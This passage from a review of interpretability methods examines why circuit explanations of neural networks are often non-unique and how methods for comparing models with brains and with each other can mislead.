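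Testing on new photographs did not solve the problem either, because a fitted transformation can misrepresent the mechanism and still generalize. Brain scores also depend on a fitted linear map, so they could favour the wrong model in the same way. Avitan and Golan caution that their simulations of behaviour can't show how severe this would be with brain recordings. Real comparisons are harder in one respect, because the human brain is never among the candidate models.

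A stricter comparison can reveal differences that a flexible one misses. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling and colleagues, 2026) compared vision models with fMRI recordings of people watching videos. Very different models matched the brain about equally well by the usual measures. The researchers then tested whether a model that matched one brain region also reproduced that region's similarities to other regions. These similarities were stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them.

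### Thousands of explanations for one network

An account of how a single network works is identifiable if the evidence allows only that account. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested identifiability on a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so it was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit, meaning every subset of units and connections that links the inputs to the output.

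The researchers kept the 85 circuits that still gave all the right answers with the rest of the network deleted. They then looked for logical operations that each unit could be carrying out. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and the two have different intermediate steps.

A single unit can often be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are (invented numbers). The unit computes "a or b" if activations above 0.2 count as "true", but "a and b" if the cut-off is 0.6. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

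Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They ran the network on one input, replaced some activations with those from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried two algorithms for XOR. Both passed perfectly, and they could be matched to the network in a total of 159 different ways.

The median number of explanations found through circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, which is mildly encouraging for language models, since they learn many tasks. But no network in the size experiment had exactly one circuit interpretation.

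For many practical purposes, it is reasonable to accept an explanation that lets people predict and control the network, even if other explanations also fit. But deciding whether a model and a person share a mechanism requires knowing which of the competing algorithms the model actually runs.

### Criteria that narrow the choice

Preferring the smallest circuit, as an extra criterion, does not always single one out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either unit alone reproduces the network's behaviour, so there are two equally small circuits. Stronger definitions of "smallest", such as those in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), don't break the tie.

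Intervening on single units can show whether a proposed circuit leaves out a backup unit, such as a unit B that takes over when unit A is switched off. If A were the whole mechanism, switching it off would always give an output of 0. In the real network, B keeps the output unchanged, so only the circuit containing both units predicts the result. This test is close to the criterion of completeness in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which requires that removing parts of a circuit have the same effect as removing them from the whole network. A circuit can't always be both complete and minimal, because including the backup unit makes it more complete but less minimal.

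Another restriction is on the functions researchers use to match activations to the steps of an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network if these functions can be arbitrarily complex. In experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights, and it held up on new data. Allowing only linear functions avoids this problem, but is justified only if the network stores the information linearly.

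The choice of intervention also matters. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 units that affected how a small Qwen model answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect. Giving the selected units the values they had on other capital questions also changed almost nothing. The units were nearly constant across questions, so the model needed them to be active but apparently did not use them to tell Paris from Stockholm. Zeroing alone would have suggested that they hold the answer.

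Yavuz then tested questions that require an intermediate step, such as finding the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower. Replacing the activations of 12 selected units with those from a question about the country usually made the model rank "France" above "Paris". Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Subsets with no units in common were each enough to change the ranking in 3 of 10 cases in one small language model, 7 of 10 in a second and 7 of 8 in a third. The problem that Méloux and colleagues found in toy networks therefore also occurs in real language models, although the subsets were less often interchangeable when the model was confident of its answer.

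Some of the ambiguity comes from researchers' own choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the evidence for a circuit depended on them. The resulting circuits behaved differently, so they were not just different descriptions of one mechanism.

### Comparing networks without interpreting them

If a network has many valid interpretations, comparing two networks using just one interpretation of each can mislead. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require choosing an interpretation. They make variants of each network that keep its mechanism by altering only parts that don't matter for the task. If two networks share a mechanism, the first should resemble the second at least as closely as it resembles its own variants.

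In each of n rounds, they make one comparison starting from each network. They count the number of times, s, that a network's representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Their measure, congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks are indistinguishable, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so s is close to n and congruity is close to 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and congruity is 0.

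To check the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built transformers that run them. Four sort the list, and two count to find duplicates. The researchers made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high for networks running the same program. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so congruity also reflects how similar two programs are.

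They then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected.

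This is a better test than a brain score, because the researchers have shown that it can distinguish between known mechanisms. But for the language models, they had to know which parts don't matter, and they relied on published circuits for that. The method therefore still requires finding a circuit, though not interpreting it, and more than one circuit can account for the same behavior. It also can't yet compare a model with a person, since nobody can make variants of a brain that preserve its mechanism.

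### Evidence that architectures converge

These ambiguities would matter less if networks of different designs ended up alike anyway. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow and improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world. They found that more capable models overlap more in which items they represent as similar, even when some learned from text and others from images. They argue that the more tasks a network learns, the fewer representations suit all of them, which resembles the contravariance principle.

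A better control removed part of this evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that making networks wider or deeper can by itself raise similarity scores. To correct for this, they shuffled the inputs so that the two networks' inputs no longer matched, then measured how similar the networks still appeared. After the correction, the trend towards greater overall similarity largely disappeared. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that a correction of this kind changed the trend in one family of models from 0.68 to −0.85.

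*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that several measures of agreement about close neighbours still rise with model size after the correction. Two networks may agree in this way, by both placing "doctor" next to "nurse", while disagreeing about how close the two words are and how either relates to "gravel". So there is real convergence, but it is narrower than the original hypothesis suggests.

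It is less clear whether networks also converge on the brain. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, review 25 fMRI studies and conclude that they support the hypothesis, but the results they describe are more mixed. Some studies found that larger models match the brain better. Lin and colleagues found that this advantage shrank or reversed once they controlled for the number of dimensions in the models' vectors.

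Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child hears, already match the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. This weakens the objection that language models can only resemble people after reading far more text than anyone could. But it also counts against the idea that models keep converging with the brain as they train, because the extra training improved their text prediction without bringing them closer to the brain. The result deserves some caution because the study used the short passages on which sentence length and position explain much of GPT-2's score.

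### Which errors the tests can catch

Differences between transformers and brains do not by themselves make accounts of a model's internals unreliable. The XOR network had tens of thousands of explanations, even though nobody was comparing it with a person. Still, some errors come from expecting a model to be organized like a human mind, and these need different remedies from errors that could arise with any network.

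The risk of looking only for human procedures, such as carrying the one, is greatest with methods that start from a candidate algorithm, because researchers have no systematic way to choose candidates and naturally think of familiar ones. Interventions can expose the mistake if the human procedure and the real mechanism would respond to them differently, and so can predictions on new inputs if the two would behave differently there. The Clock and the Pizza give the same answer to every sum, so checking more answers would never distinguish them, but checking the scores for opposite numbers would.

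Passing such a test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the XOR network, and both passed every intervention. If people used one of those algorithms and had never thought of the other, testing only the human one would have made the network look human. The remedy is to test a serious nonhuman alternative as well, using inputs and interventions for which the two algorithms predict different results. Avitan and Golan likewise recommend choosing stimuli on which the candidate models make different predictions.

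Most of the errors that other researchers have found can occur even when the person doing the study doesn't expect to find a human mind. For example, confounds and overly flexible fits could just as easily mislead someone studying a brain or a network that nobody thinks is humanlike.

Testing predictions on held-out data catches patterns that don't carry over, as when truth probes fail on sentences with "not". It misses confounds that are also present in the new data, such as a word's position in a story, and it failed to identify the right model in many of Avitan and Golan's simulations. Interventions can show that information is present but unused, and they can rule out proposed circuits that omit a backup component. They can't guarantee a unique explanation, and setting units to zero can make those units look more informative than they are.

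These tests can provide strong evidence for a claim such as "this model represents subjects and objects in this layer and uses them to choose the next word". To support the claim that a model uses one particular algorithm, researchers also need to know whether their method can distinguish that algorithm from alternatives. They can check this by building networks that solve the same task in different ways and applying the method to each. If the method detects the favoured algorithm in all of them, the same result in a language model is very weak evidence that the model uses it.
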